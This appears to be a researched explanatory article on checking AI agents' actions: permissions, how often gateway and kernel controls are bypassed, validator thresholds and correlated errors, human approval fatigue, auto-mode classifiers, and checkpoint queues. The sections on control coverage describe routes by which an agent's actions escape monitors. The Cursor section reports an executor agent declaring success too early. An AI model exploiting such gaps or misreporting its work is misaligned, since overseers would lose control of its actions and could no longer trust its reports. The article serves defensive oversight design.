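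Deriving permissions from the user's request or a fixed workflow therefore seems safer than letting each agent choose the next agent's permissions. Tran-Truong and colleagues used permissions to reduce leaks from 84% to 20% in 90 test runs, and all the tasks still succeeded. But they also prove that permissions alone can't prevent every leak to a destination that a worker is allowed to use and outsiders can read. For example, the claims worker needs permission to email the manufacturer, but that permission doesn't determine what the email contains.

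### What share of actions the controls checked

All these methods work only for actions that reach the check. Many companies check actions with a gateway, a program on the connection between agents and their tools. Suppose a worker asks a tool to produce the monthly refund report. The gateway checks that request, and the tool then starts a program that reads the customer database, writes a file and sends it to an accountant. None of these later steps crosses that connection, so the gateway has checked only the first step.

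*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measured how often this happens. It lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight arrangements of controls, including one with no controls. A basic gateway should always cover one of the 15 routes. Permission checks in the agent's own software should always cover five, and a control in the operating system's kernel (its core) should always cover 13. For some routes, coverage depends on the set-up. For example, the controls cover a sub-agent only if it sends its calls through the same software as its parent or inherits the same settings.

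To test these predictions, Toyoda and colleagues replayed a fixed set of 15 actions through real agent software, without a language model, so that every run was the same. Before each run, they confirmed that the control could refuse a forbidden action. They then compared the control's log with a separate record from the kernel. They counted an action as checked if the control evaluated it, as prevented if something else, such as a network filter, blocked it, and as bypassed if it took effect without the control evaluating it.

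The agent software's permission checks and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls among the 15 actions. The other eight actions, which included writing files and starting programs, took effect unchecked. The kernel control, ActPlane, checked seven of these eight and none of the tool calls. The two arrangements combined would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, but Toyoda and colleagues didn't run them together.

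These shares describe a test set, so they don't mean that half of an agent's ordinary actions go unchecked. The 15 actions used only four of the 15 routes, and none involved a sub-agent. Toyoda and colleagues classed FORGE as a control inside the agent's software based on its documentation, without testing it. FORGE also covers web requests made through two common programming libraries, so it may cover somewhat more than that category suggests.

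A gate can also check an action and wrongly allow it, as the shop's $200 limit did with the $180 refund. A kernel control has a similar weakness because it can identify a file or a network address but not the customer, the order or the agent's task. It could stop a report program from contacting an unknown server, but it couldn't detect that a refund was too large.

To improve coverage, the shop could block outgoing connections by default and make sub-agents inherit their parent's checks. It could also regularly compare the gate's log with the payment service's records. A refund without a matching decision would reveal a gap. The shop can also keep the payment service's password from the agents. FORGE can add such a credential to a web request after approving it, so the payment service would reject any request that skipped the check, because it would lack the credential.

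## Validation by language models and by people

A policy gate can compare a refund with the price of the headphones, but a language model or a person has to judge from the customer's photo whether the headphones are broken. Both make mistakes, and a second validator often repeats the mistakes of the first.

### Rare violations and the choice of threshold

Suppose the shop's agents take 10,000 actions in a month, and 100 of those actions break the rules. A validator that catches 90% of violations and wrongly rejects 2% of permitted actions would stop 90 violations, miss 10, and block 198 of the 9,900 permitted actions.

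If violations make up a share $v$ of all actions, and the validator catches a share $d$ of them and wrongly rejects a share $f$ of the rest, the share of its alarms that are genuine is

$$\frac{v\,d}{v\,d + (1-v)\,f}$$

With the shop's numbers, 31% of alarms are genuine. If the agents improve and only 0.1% of their actions break the rules, that share falls to 4%, or about 22 false alarms for every genuine one, even though the validator is as good as before. The staff who handle the alarms therefore have more reason to ignore them as the agents improve.

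Many validators return a probability, and the developer chooses the threshold at which to stop an action. A lower threshold catches more violations but also rejects more good work. If a missed violation costs $M$ and a false rejection costs $F$, the validator should stop an action when its probability $q$ of being a violation satisfies

$$q > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a wrong refund costs the shop 20 times as much as an unnecessary refusal, the shop should stop any refund with more than about a 5% chance of being wrong. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the refunds rated at 5% are wrong.

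Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives real figures for this trade-off. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, and its auto mode approves or blocks actions in place of the user. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. A second stage reasons at more length about the actions the first stage flagged, and clears most of them. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised missed dangerous actions to 17%.

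On the shop's 10,000 actions, the first stage alone would miss about 7 violations and stop 842 good actions, while the full system would miss 17 and stop 40. The second stage is worth having unless a missed violation is more than roughly 80 times as bad as a false rejection. For a programming agent, a false rejection usually means one retry, but a missed violation could delete a company's data. The 17% miss rate is also uncertain because Anthropic tested the system on only 52 real dangerous actions, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

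### Decision Gate: code for facts, a model for judgement

*Think Before You Act: Decision Gate for LLM Agents* (2026) describes JevAct, a system that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. Ordinary code calculates facts, and a decision model called Kev answers the questions that need judgement. A decision model returns a probability for each answer on a fixed list and writes no text, whereas the PolicyGuard verifier described earlier writes an explanation.

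Before deployment, a language model reads the written policy and, for each tool that changes data, writes yes/no questions, a rule that combines the answers, and code that calculates facts such as dates and amounts. An airline policy produced 86 questions for six tools. Kev then answers these questions for recorded calls, and the system drops any question whose answers confidently indicate a violation in more than 10% of a tool's calls, on the assumption that real violations are rare. This removed 17 of the 86 questions. The filter doesn't check Kev's answers against correct ones, so it could also remove a good question about a violation that agents commit often.

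In the refund service, JevAct would work like this:

1. The payment worker proposes a $180 refund.
2. JevAct holds the call because it would change data. Lookups and most messages go ahead unchecked.
3. The code compares the amount with the item price and reports any violation that the records make certain.
4. Kev reads the policy, the conversation and the proposed call. It answers questions such as whether the customer asked for this refund. If the probability of "yes" is 5% or less, the answer counts as "no". Anything higher counts as "yes".
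5. If the code finds a violation or the answers fail the rule, JevAct discards the proposal and tells the worker why. The worker can correct the call, ask the customer for information or explain why it can't help.

The worker gets two chances to revise. After that, its next proposal goes ahead without another check. This prevents an endless loop, but a worker that keeps proposing a forbidden payment can still make it. A shop would probably want to send the third proposal to a member of staff.

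The 5% threshold is lenient. If Kev's probabilities were calibrated, the threshold would make sense only if a false rejection were 19 times as bad as a missed violation. In a test on 260 airline calls, Kev alone caught 32 of the 101 incorrect calls and wrongly flagged 2 of the 159 correct ones. A different threshold could not have fixed all the misses, because 42 of the incorrect calls broke none of the airline's policies that the prepared questions covered. Those calls were wrong because they didn't match what the customer wanted.

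JevAct helped most on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark described earlier. The share of tasks that an agent completed in all three attempts rose for all eight agent models, by 16.9 percentage points on average. With Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. On these tasks, JevAct also checks whether an agent is giving up on a customer before trying every required step, which may explain much of the gain. On the airline tasks, four of six models improved and two got worse.

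A smaller airline test, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and one attempt at each task, shows which parts of JevAct mattered.

| Check | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|
| None | 50.0% |
| Every change sent back once, right or wrong | 50.0% |
| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and Kev's questions | 72.0% |

Most of the improvement came from code, and the difference between 68% and 72% is only two of the 50 tasks. Another result supports this: the smallest version of Kev caught none of the 101 incorrect calls, yet JevAct with this version still raised airline success by 2 to 7 points with all four agents tested.

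Some of the benefit may come from giving the agent a second chance. With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, sending back every change for reconsideration raised the share of tasks completed in all three attempts from 32% to 42%, as much as the full system did. With GPT-4.1, this made almost no difference, while the full system raised the share from 26% to 40%. The telecom gain also disappeared when a different model simulated the customer. The results are good evidence for checking facts with code but weaker evidence for using the judge.

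### Why a second validator may add little

The shop might respond to its 10 missed violations by adding another validator. If the second one also misses 10% of violations, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it will catch nine of the ten. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, it will catch none. For two validators that each miss a share $m$ of violations,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \varphi\,m(1-m)$$

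where $\varphi$ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent mistakes to 1 for identical ones. With $m$ at 10% and $\varphi$ at 0.39, the two validators would together miss 4.5 of the 100 violations, compared with one if they were independent.

The 0.39 is a measured value, though for errors of all kinds. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that would be worth as much as $k$ correlated ones is

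$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\varphi}}$$

where $\bar{\varphi}$ is the average correlation between pairs. Nine models gave the equivalent of 2.2 independent votes, and no number of additional models with the same correlation could raise this above 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best single model beat the majority by 84.2% to 77.7%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the first set. Some of these sentences are ambiguous even to people, but Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

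Stronger models don't necessarily make more independent validators. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the vote didn't always select it.

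The validator may also share the worker's mistakes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (*When Does Verification Pay Off?*, 2025) tested 37 models on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured how much a validator's acceptance raised the chance that an answer was right. Validators from a different model family raised it most, and models that checked their own work raised it least. More capable models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. On questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that all six models tested accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. A validator from another family is therefore a sensible default, but it won't be fully independent.

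Correlated errors also limit cascades, in which a cheap validator decides the clear cases and passes doubtful ones to a stronger model. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used a decision model called Jev to choose the better of two answers. Jev's choice was final when its confidence was above a threshold, and otherwise the pair went to GPT-6. Of 1,610 pairs, 31% went to GPT-6. The cascade was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

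Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, got less encouraging results with the same decision model. When Jev was confidently wrong about whether a piece of work met a criterion, other models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time. The rate would have been 50.3% if their errors had been independent. The best cascade beat the best single judge by only 2.7 percentage points.

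The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues included mathematics and programming, where a stronger model can work out an answer that a weaker one can't. Rao and Callison-Burch mostly used ratings of essays, conversations and chatbot replies, where longer reasoning gave little advantage.

In either case, the first model's confident mistakes never reach the second model, so developers need to test the threshold on their own cases. Li and colleagues estimated that choosing the threshold that looked best on about 100 labelled examples carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. A more cautious method that allowed for the small sample reduced that risk to about 5%.

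### Showing reviewers different evidence

Validators may also make different mistakes if they see different information. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, tried this in July 2026 with large groups of agents that wrote a database program from its manual. Lin explains in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that some reviewers received a worker's full transcript, some only its output, and others only the codebase. Cursor also varied the reviewers' models. No single kind of reviewer caught everything, but different kinds complemented each other.

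Each view has a weakness. A transcript can show that a worker skipped a test, but it also contains the worker's arguments for its result, which may persuade the reviewer. The output alone leaves out those arguments, but it also doesn't show how the worker reached the result. The codebase shows whether a change fits with everything else, but not necessarily what the worker was supposed to do.

Lin suspects that this stacked review did much to maintain quality but gives no catch rates for the different reviewers, so the evidence is only qualitative. Cursor also changed the planning instructions, the handling of conflicts and the version-control system, so it's unclear how much the reviewers contributed to the agents' better results.

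Anthropic varied the information given to auto mode's classifier, the model that approves or blocks an agent's actions, and found that more evidence can make a validator worse. In auto mode, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. When it also received those, it missed more actions that went beyond the user's request. With only the tool calls, it missed fewer than in the standard setup, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

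Leaving out the tools' results also protects the classifier from prompt injection. But the classifier then can't distinguish an identifier the agent found in a database from one it made up. In the refund service, a validator without tool results would see the $180 payment but not the item list that showed why it was wrong.

### What a person sees before approving an action

A person may notice things that another model would miss. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three language models had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1–0.3. But a person can use this advantage only if the approval request contains the right information.

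*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of approval request on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the full invoices into a file called `report.csv` and asks for permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer has to know how the agent made the file to recognize that the request is unsafe.

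| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last version added a sentence explaining that the file contained raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. People approved fewer unsafe requests with this version than with the full log, but the difference could be due to chance. This version also depends on software to work out the consequence correctly, and that software detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test.

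Ordinary software often shows people much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user approval had contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A command such as `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script it runs can contain anything.

At 33 seconds each, a person working without a break could judge roughly 108 requests an hour. Reviewing all 10,000 of the shop's actions would take about 92 hours, but reviewing only the 288 that its validator stopped would take less than three.

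If staff could overrule the validator on those 288 actions and made mistakes at the lowest rate in the study, they would approve about 22 of the 90 violations and refuse 28 of the 198 good actions. The combined system would refuse 170 fewer good actions than the validator alone, but it would let through 32 violations instead of 10. This estimate may be optimistic, because half the requests in the study were unsafe and people tend to be less alert when problems are rare.

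### Habitual approval

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of actions if only 1% were harmful. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they seem to examine some requests more closely than others.

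Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a programming session, the testing company replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers may have been less careful than usual, since they knew they were in a test environment and had no work of their own to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. But a drop from 17% to 5% during the session is hard to explain if the testers were judging each request on its merits. They refused only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. The testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands, so having people like these check what auto mode allowed would have added little.

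Software developers describe a similar problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how developers make permission decisions, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working, and not necessarily greater trust in the agent.

Reducing the number of requests doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, and 7 of them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond the user's request.

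One group judged every action and approved 40.3% of those seven. For a second group, a model first cleared the routine actions, leaving 10 to judge, and people approved 46.1%. A third group wrote its own rules for when the assistant could act, had to ask or must never act. They mostly chose "ask", received 10.9 requests on average and approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

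People spent only about two minutes on their decisions, which was too short to measure long-term fatigue. The third group's result is also less reliable, because it included only actions that people's own rules had referred to them, and Yan assigned later recruits to this group without randomisation. Even so, nearly halving the number of requests didn't make the second group more careful. The "never" rules, however, blocked 31 excessive actions without asking anyone.

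### Automatic approval and how often people step in

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans. Many users had already stopped reviewing actions individually, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. A classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions is a clear improvement for these users, but it may be worse for someone who reads every request carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

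Auto mode also checks the task an orchestrator gives a sub-agent before the sub-agent starts, and can refuse it. The sub-agent receives the task in the same form as a user's request, so a classifier that monitored only the sub-agent might treat an unauthorised task as authorised. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews all the sub-agent's actions and adds a warning to the result if it finds a problem. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks a person to decide.

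Anthropic's evidence from real use favours auto mode but is limited. Among sessions its safety system had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a separate test, none of 720 prompt-injection attacks succeeded with auto mode on. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the test left little for auto mode to improve.

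An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used deliberately ambiguous requests and found a miss rate significantly higher than 17%. One important reason was that auto mode doesn't check edits to files inside the project. Anthropic left these edits out to save time and because users can review and undo them later, but the option to undo edits protects only users who review them. Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an index of agents' work on the code-sharing site GitHub, found no human reviewer for 44.3% of the agent-written changes that projects had accepted. The sample was 230 changes from May and June 2026 and would not show reviews done outside GitHub.

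Outside programming, people stepped in more often, at least until recently. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed developers between July and October 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Of 60 systems in use or on trial, 68% took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Many of the developers came from the researchers' professional networks, so the survey doesn't represent all companies. The number of steps between interventions has probably risen since then. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

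Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams about how they check results. Every team that used a language model as a judge combined it with human review. In at least two of these teams, the model gave each response a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-scoring responses along with a random sample of the high-scoring ones. In this process, only the random sample can reveal bad responses that the model scored highly.

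## Delay and queues at a shared checkpoint

A check delays work by the time it takes to run, and the work may also have to wait until the checker is free. The running time depends only on the checker, but the wait depends on how much work other agents are sending. When several hundred agents share one validator, a result can wait two hours for a 20-second check.

### Checking time and waiting time

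Queueing theory describes the wait with two rates. The arrival rate $\lambda$ is the number of items that reach the checkpoint per minute, and the service rate $\mu$ is the number the checker can finish per minute if it never runs out of work. Their ratio is the utilisation, the share of the time that the checker is busy:

$$\rho = \frac{\lambda}{\mu}$$

For a single checker, the average time from an item's arrival to its verdict is

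$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

This total includes the check itself, which takes $1/\mu$ on average. A validator that needs 20 seconds per result has a service rate of 3 a minute, and its delays grow like this:

| Results arriving per minute | Utilisation | Average wait | Wait plus check |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | 50% | 20 s | 40 s |
| 2.4 | 80% | 80 s | 100 s |
| 2.7 | 90% | 3 min | 3 min 20 s |
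| 2.97 | 99% | 33 min | 33 min 20 s |

Between the second and third rows, arrivals rise by an eighth and the wait more than doubles. A validator that is busy 90% of the time has little spare capacity for a surge in arrivals, even though it may look well used.

The formula assumes that items arrive independently at a steady average rate, that the checker takes them in order, and that checking times follow an exponential distribution, with many short checks and a few long ones. It also requires $\lambda$ to be smaller than $\mu$. Agents' results often don't arrive independently. An orchestrator that starts twenty workers together may get twenty results back together, and such bursts make the average wait longer than the formula predicts.

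### Three hundred workers and one validator

Suppose 300 workers share this validator and each finishes a task every 30 minutes. They send it 10 results a minute, and it can handle 3. Utilisation is 333%, so the formula no longer applies and the queue grows by 7 results a minute. After an hour, 420 results are waiting, and the next to arrive will wait 140 minutes.

That assumes workers start new tasks without waiting for a verdict. If they wait, the queue stops growing, because waiting workers submit nothing new. But the validator still finishes only 3 results a minute, so each worker completes one task every 100 minutes, spending 30 minutes working and 70 at the checkpoint. On average, 210 of the 300 workers are idle, and a team of about 90 would produce almost as much.

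Three validators could handle 9 results a minute, which is still too few. Four could handle 12, which would lower utilisation to 83%. If the four take results from one shared queue, the average wait is about 20 seconds. If each has its own queue and the software assigns results at random, the average wait is 100 seconds, because a result can be stuck behind a slow check while another validator is idle. Both arrangements have little spare capacity. If a faster model cut the workers' time from 30 minutes to 25, they would send 12 results a minute and the queue would again grow without limit.

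### Uneven checks and hurried reviewers

Two validators with the same average speed can cause very different delays. When checking times don't follow the exponential pattern, the average wait before a check starts is

$$W_q = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+c^2}{2}\cdot m$$

where $m$ is the average checking time and $c^2$ measures how much checking times vary (the variance divided by the square of the average). If every check takes exactly 20 seconds, $c^2$ is zero and the average wait at 90% utilisation is 90 seconds. If 19 checks in 20 take 10 seconds and the other takes three and a half minutes, the average check still takes 20 seconds, but the average wait is almost nine minutes. Sending the difficult cases to a separate queue can therefore help everyone else.

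Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use this formula to show how AI can speed up the average task and still lengthen the queue. In their example, a task takes about an hour by hand. With an AI draft, review takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that escapes review and comes back as extra work. The average task time falls to 51 minutes, while $c^2$ rises from 0.10 to 1.25. With one task arriving every two hours, the average wait rises from 33 minutes to 42. The shorter task time offsets the longer wait, so the total is about 93 minutes with or without AI. Above roughly three tasks every four hours, the queue is also shorter with AI, because the manual team is then close to its limit.

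Their more worrying result concerns what a queue does to the quality of checking. A minute spent on one draft delays everything behind it, so a reviewer who wants to keep total costs down should check a draft only if its chance of containing an error is above

$$\pi^* = \frac{\theta}{\kappa K}$$

Here $\theta$ is the loss from using a unit of the reviewer's time, including the delay to other work, $\kappa$ is how quickly reviewing removes errors, and $K$ is the loss from a missed error. A longer queue raises $\theta$, so more drafts pass unread. In one example, risky drafts become more common and the threshold rises from 11% to 33%, so the reviewer reads a smaller range of drafts even though more drafts are wrong.

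Bartolucci and Vivo's mathematical model uses invented numbers, and they didn't test it on real reviewers, but it suggests that developers should treat a long queue for human review as a safety problem. A gate made of fixed rules won't check less thoroughly when it is busy, though a developer may be tempted to let work through unchecked when the gate times out.

### Cursor's attempts to coordinate hundreds of agents

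Cursor ran into several of these problems when it set hundreds of agents to build a web browser from scratch. Its engineer Wilson Lin first described the work in January 2026.

In the first design, all agents had the same role and shared a file that listed who was doing what. Before changing the file, an agent had to take a lock, which only one agent could hold at a time. The lock created the same kind of queue as a single checker, although it didn't check any work. Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that even when locking worked correctly, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Lin's longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, puts the output at one to three. If waiting for the lock were the only problem, an output of two or three would mean that each agent needed the lock for a third to a half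 of its working time.

Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent read it. This reduced the overhead, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks because no agent was responsible for the whole project.

In the next design, a planner set out the approach, an executor assigned tasks to workers, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to run another. This solved many of the coordination problems, but the slowest worker now held up the system. If 99 workers finish in ten minutes and one takes an hour, a judge that waits for all of them leaves the 99 idle for 50 minutes.

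Cursor removed the separate planner and judge and gave their work to the executor, which then had to plan, assign tasks, review code, merge changes and decide when the project was finished. The executor began to stop at random, do the workers' tasks itself and declare success too early. In the next design, planners could hand parts of the project to sub-planners. Each worker changed its own copy of the code and sent one report to the planner that had requested the task.

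Cursor had also added an integrator, an agent that checked quality across the project and merged the workers' changes. Hundreds of workers had to go through it, and it soon became a bottleneck. Rewriting its instructions didn't help, so Cursor removed it. The system later peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of code changes) an hour. To keep up, a single integrator would have had to handle each commit in about 3.6 seconds. Lin doesn't report how long the integrator took or how many bad changes it stopped, so it's hard to judge what Cursor lost by removing it.

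### Accepting a small rate of errors

Removing the integrator didn't remove every check. When Cursor required every commit to be completely correct, a single typo could stop the whole system. Many agents left their own tasks to fix it at the same time and overwrote each other's work. With a strict check on shared code, one agent's mistake can make every other agent's work fail too.

Cursor decided to tolerate small errors and rely on agents to fix them soon afterward. In an interview with the software developer Simon Willison, Wilson Lin said that perfect commits could be a "synchronization bottleneck" and that the error rate stayed stable (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). At the peak, about 2,000 agents ran across several machines, with around 300 on each.

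A stable error rate is plausible. The average number of open errors equals the rate at which new ones appear times the average time to fix one. If 1% of 1,000 hourly commits broke something and each repair took six minutes, one error would be open on average. The number would grow if repairs became slower or caused new errors. The calculation covers only errors that someone notices. A compiler reports a misspelled name immediately, but code that compiles and does the wrong thing may go unnoticed for months.

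Lin suggests keeping a separate, clean version of the code. An agent would regularly take a snapshot and fix the remaining errors before release. Checking one snapshot can cover an hour's commits. Cursor published no comparison of the strict and tolerant rules on the same task, so the size of the gain is unknown.

OpenAI made a similar choice for an internal product whose code was all written by its Codex agents. Lopopolo (2026) writes in *Harness engineering* that few checks can block a change there, because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but that this would be irresponsible where agents produce less. The volume was modest, at about 1,500 accepted changes in five months, or 3.5 per engineer per day, so people could probably have reviewed them all. The team chose not to require human review because engineers' time was its scarcest resource, which is a different problem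 from a checker that can't keep up.

### The July redesign

For its July 2026 database project, described earlier, Cursor compared its old system with a redesigned one. Workers often changed the same file at the same time, causing merge conflicts. In January, Lin had said the integrator was unnecessary partly because workers could handle these conflicts themselves. By July, Lin had concluded that workers handled them badly and tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. In the new system, a neutral agent resolves each conflict.

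This restores part of the integrator's job without bringing back its queue, because the neutral agent handles only conflicting changes. When workers flagged a file as too large, Cursor also blocked new commits to it until another agent had split it up.

With Grok 4.5 as the model, the old system accumulated more than 70,000 conflicts in under two hours, before Cursor paused it. The new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. But the old system made about 70 times as many commits per hour. It had roughly one conflict per commit, while the new system had at most about one for every two commits, if it kept up its early pace. Most of the drop in conflicts therefore came with a drop in commits.

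The neutral agent probably accounts for only part of the drop in conflicts. It resolves conflicts after they occur, so it can prevent only those that a badly handled conflict would have caused later. Splitting large files and stopping planners from duplicating each other's work address the cause more directly. In the old run, 1,173 agents worked on the most contested file, which had 7,771 conflicts, while the file with the most conflicts in the new run had 47.

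The comparison also casts doubt on commits per hour as a measure of progress. The new system passed 80% of the database tests in four hours despite committing more slowly, while the old one produced 68,000 commits and got stuck. So the 1,000 commits an hour that Cursor reached without the integrator are weak evidence that removing it helped the browser project.

### Whether the browser shows the cost of a missing gate

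Critics drew the opposite lesson from the browser. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026), published two days after Cursor's announcement, reported that the published code failed to compile, with 34 errors. The blogger checked about 100 earlier commits and found none that compiled cleanly. Recent changes had been added even though the project's automatic tests were failing. According to Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, Jason Gorman, managing director of the software consultancy Codemanship, called the project proof that agentic AI scales to produce broken software.

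The browser did work to some extent. Cursor soon added build instructions, and Willison followed them. He reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) that the browser displayed Google's home page and his own website, with visible faults such as a huge plus sign near a button. In a Hacker News discussion posted by lumpa, Willison wrote that the agents had been compiling the code all along and that outsiders had misread the failing tests on GitHub. His explanation doesn't fully answer the blogger, who had also looked for a commit that compiled.

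Both accounts can be true. At 1,000 commits an hour, 100 commits span six minutes. If agents kept introducing and fixing errors, and an average of five were unfixed at any time, fewer than 1% of commits would compile even though no single error lasted long. The critics' evidence is what one would expect from the trade-off Lin described, but that trade-off also meant that anyone who downloaded the code at an arbitrary moment was likely to get a broken version.

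The most important missing gate was therefore the one before publication. Checking one snapshot would have delayed the announcement slightly without holding up any worker. It wouldn't have established that the code was well designed, which was another of the critics' complaints.

### Adding more checkers

The simplest way to shorten a queue is to run several checks at once, as with the four validators above. This costs more, and the benefit isn't proportional to the number of checkers. In *Accelerating Continuous Integration with Parallel Batch Testing*, Fallahzadeh, Bavand and Rigby (2023) simulated different numbers of test machines using records from Ericsson and Google's Chrome browser. Extra machines helped a great deal while the queue was long, because each delay also holds up everything behind it, but they made little difference beyond a certain point.

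Parallel checkers also don't share a single view of what has been approved. Two changes to a program may each pass alone but fail when combined. Uber's SubmitQueue, which handles tens of thousands of code changes a month, deals with this by testing each change against the possible outcomes of the changes ahead of it. If change B is waiting behind change A, the system tests B both with and without A, so the right result is ready whether or not A is approved. A third change needs four tests to cover every possibility, and a tenth needs 512.

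SubmitQueue therefore predicts which tests it will need and runs those first. Juloori, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *CI at Scale* that its predictions changed so often that it stopped an estimated 40–65% of its builds early. Small changes also got stuck behind large ones. Uber's engineers redesigned the system to predict how long each build would take and skip builds it was unlikely to need. A small change can now overtake a large one if its result is the same with or without the large one. After the redesign, use of testing resources fell by about 53%, and the 95th-percentile waiting time fell by 37%.

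### Checking several items together

Batching puts several items through one check. If the batch passes, the system accepts them all, and if it fails, further checks have to find the culprit. In the simplest version, the system then checks every item separately. With batches of $n$ items that each fail with probability $p$, the average number of checks per item is

$$\frac{1}{n} + 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With batches of four and a failure rate of 1%, each result needs 0.29 checks on average. The 300 workers produce 10 results a minute, so they would need 2.9 checks a minute, which one validator could just handle. They would need 5.5 checks a minute at a failure rate of 8.5%, the rate for Chrome's builds in Fallahzadeh and colleagues' data.

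The time saved by batching depends on a batch taking about as long to check as one item. This can be true of software tests, because many changes need the same tests. A person or a language model takes nearly four times as long to read four reports as to read one, so batching them saves little time.

In the simulations by Fallahzadeh and colleagues, batches of four changes gave the same average feedback time with up to 72% fewer machines. But the simulations assumed that a batch fails only if one of its changes had failed on its own, so they left out failures caused by changes interfering with each other.

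The main drawback of testing items in batches is that a failure may not show which item is at fault. Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mierzwinski (2026), in *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection*, tried to reduce this problem for the Firefox browser by predicting which changes were likely to slow it down, then testing those sooner and in smaller batches. In a simulation, their best method needed 32.4% fewer test runs than one modelled on the current process and cut the longest time to find a culprit by 26.2%. The prediction model was only moderately good, scoring 0.694 where guessing would score 0.5, and the final test period contained just 15 harmful changes.

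Another option is to batch only when the queue is long. Mergify, which sells software for merging code changes, did this on its own projects after bursts of agent-written changes began to overwhelm its five test slots. The system sets the batch size by dividing the number of waiting changes by the number of free slots and rounding up, with a maximum of two changes per batch. In *How we made our merge queue lower its own quality bar*, Maurin (2026) reports that 74% of checks covered two changes on a busy day in June, and none did two days later.

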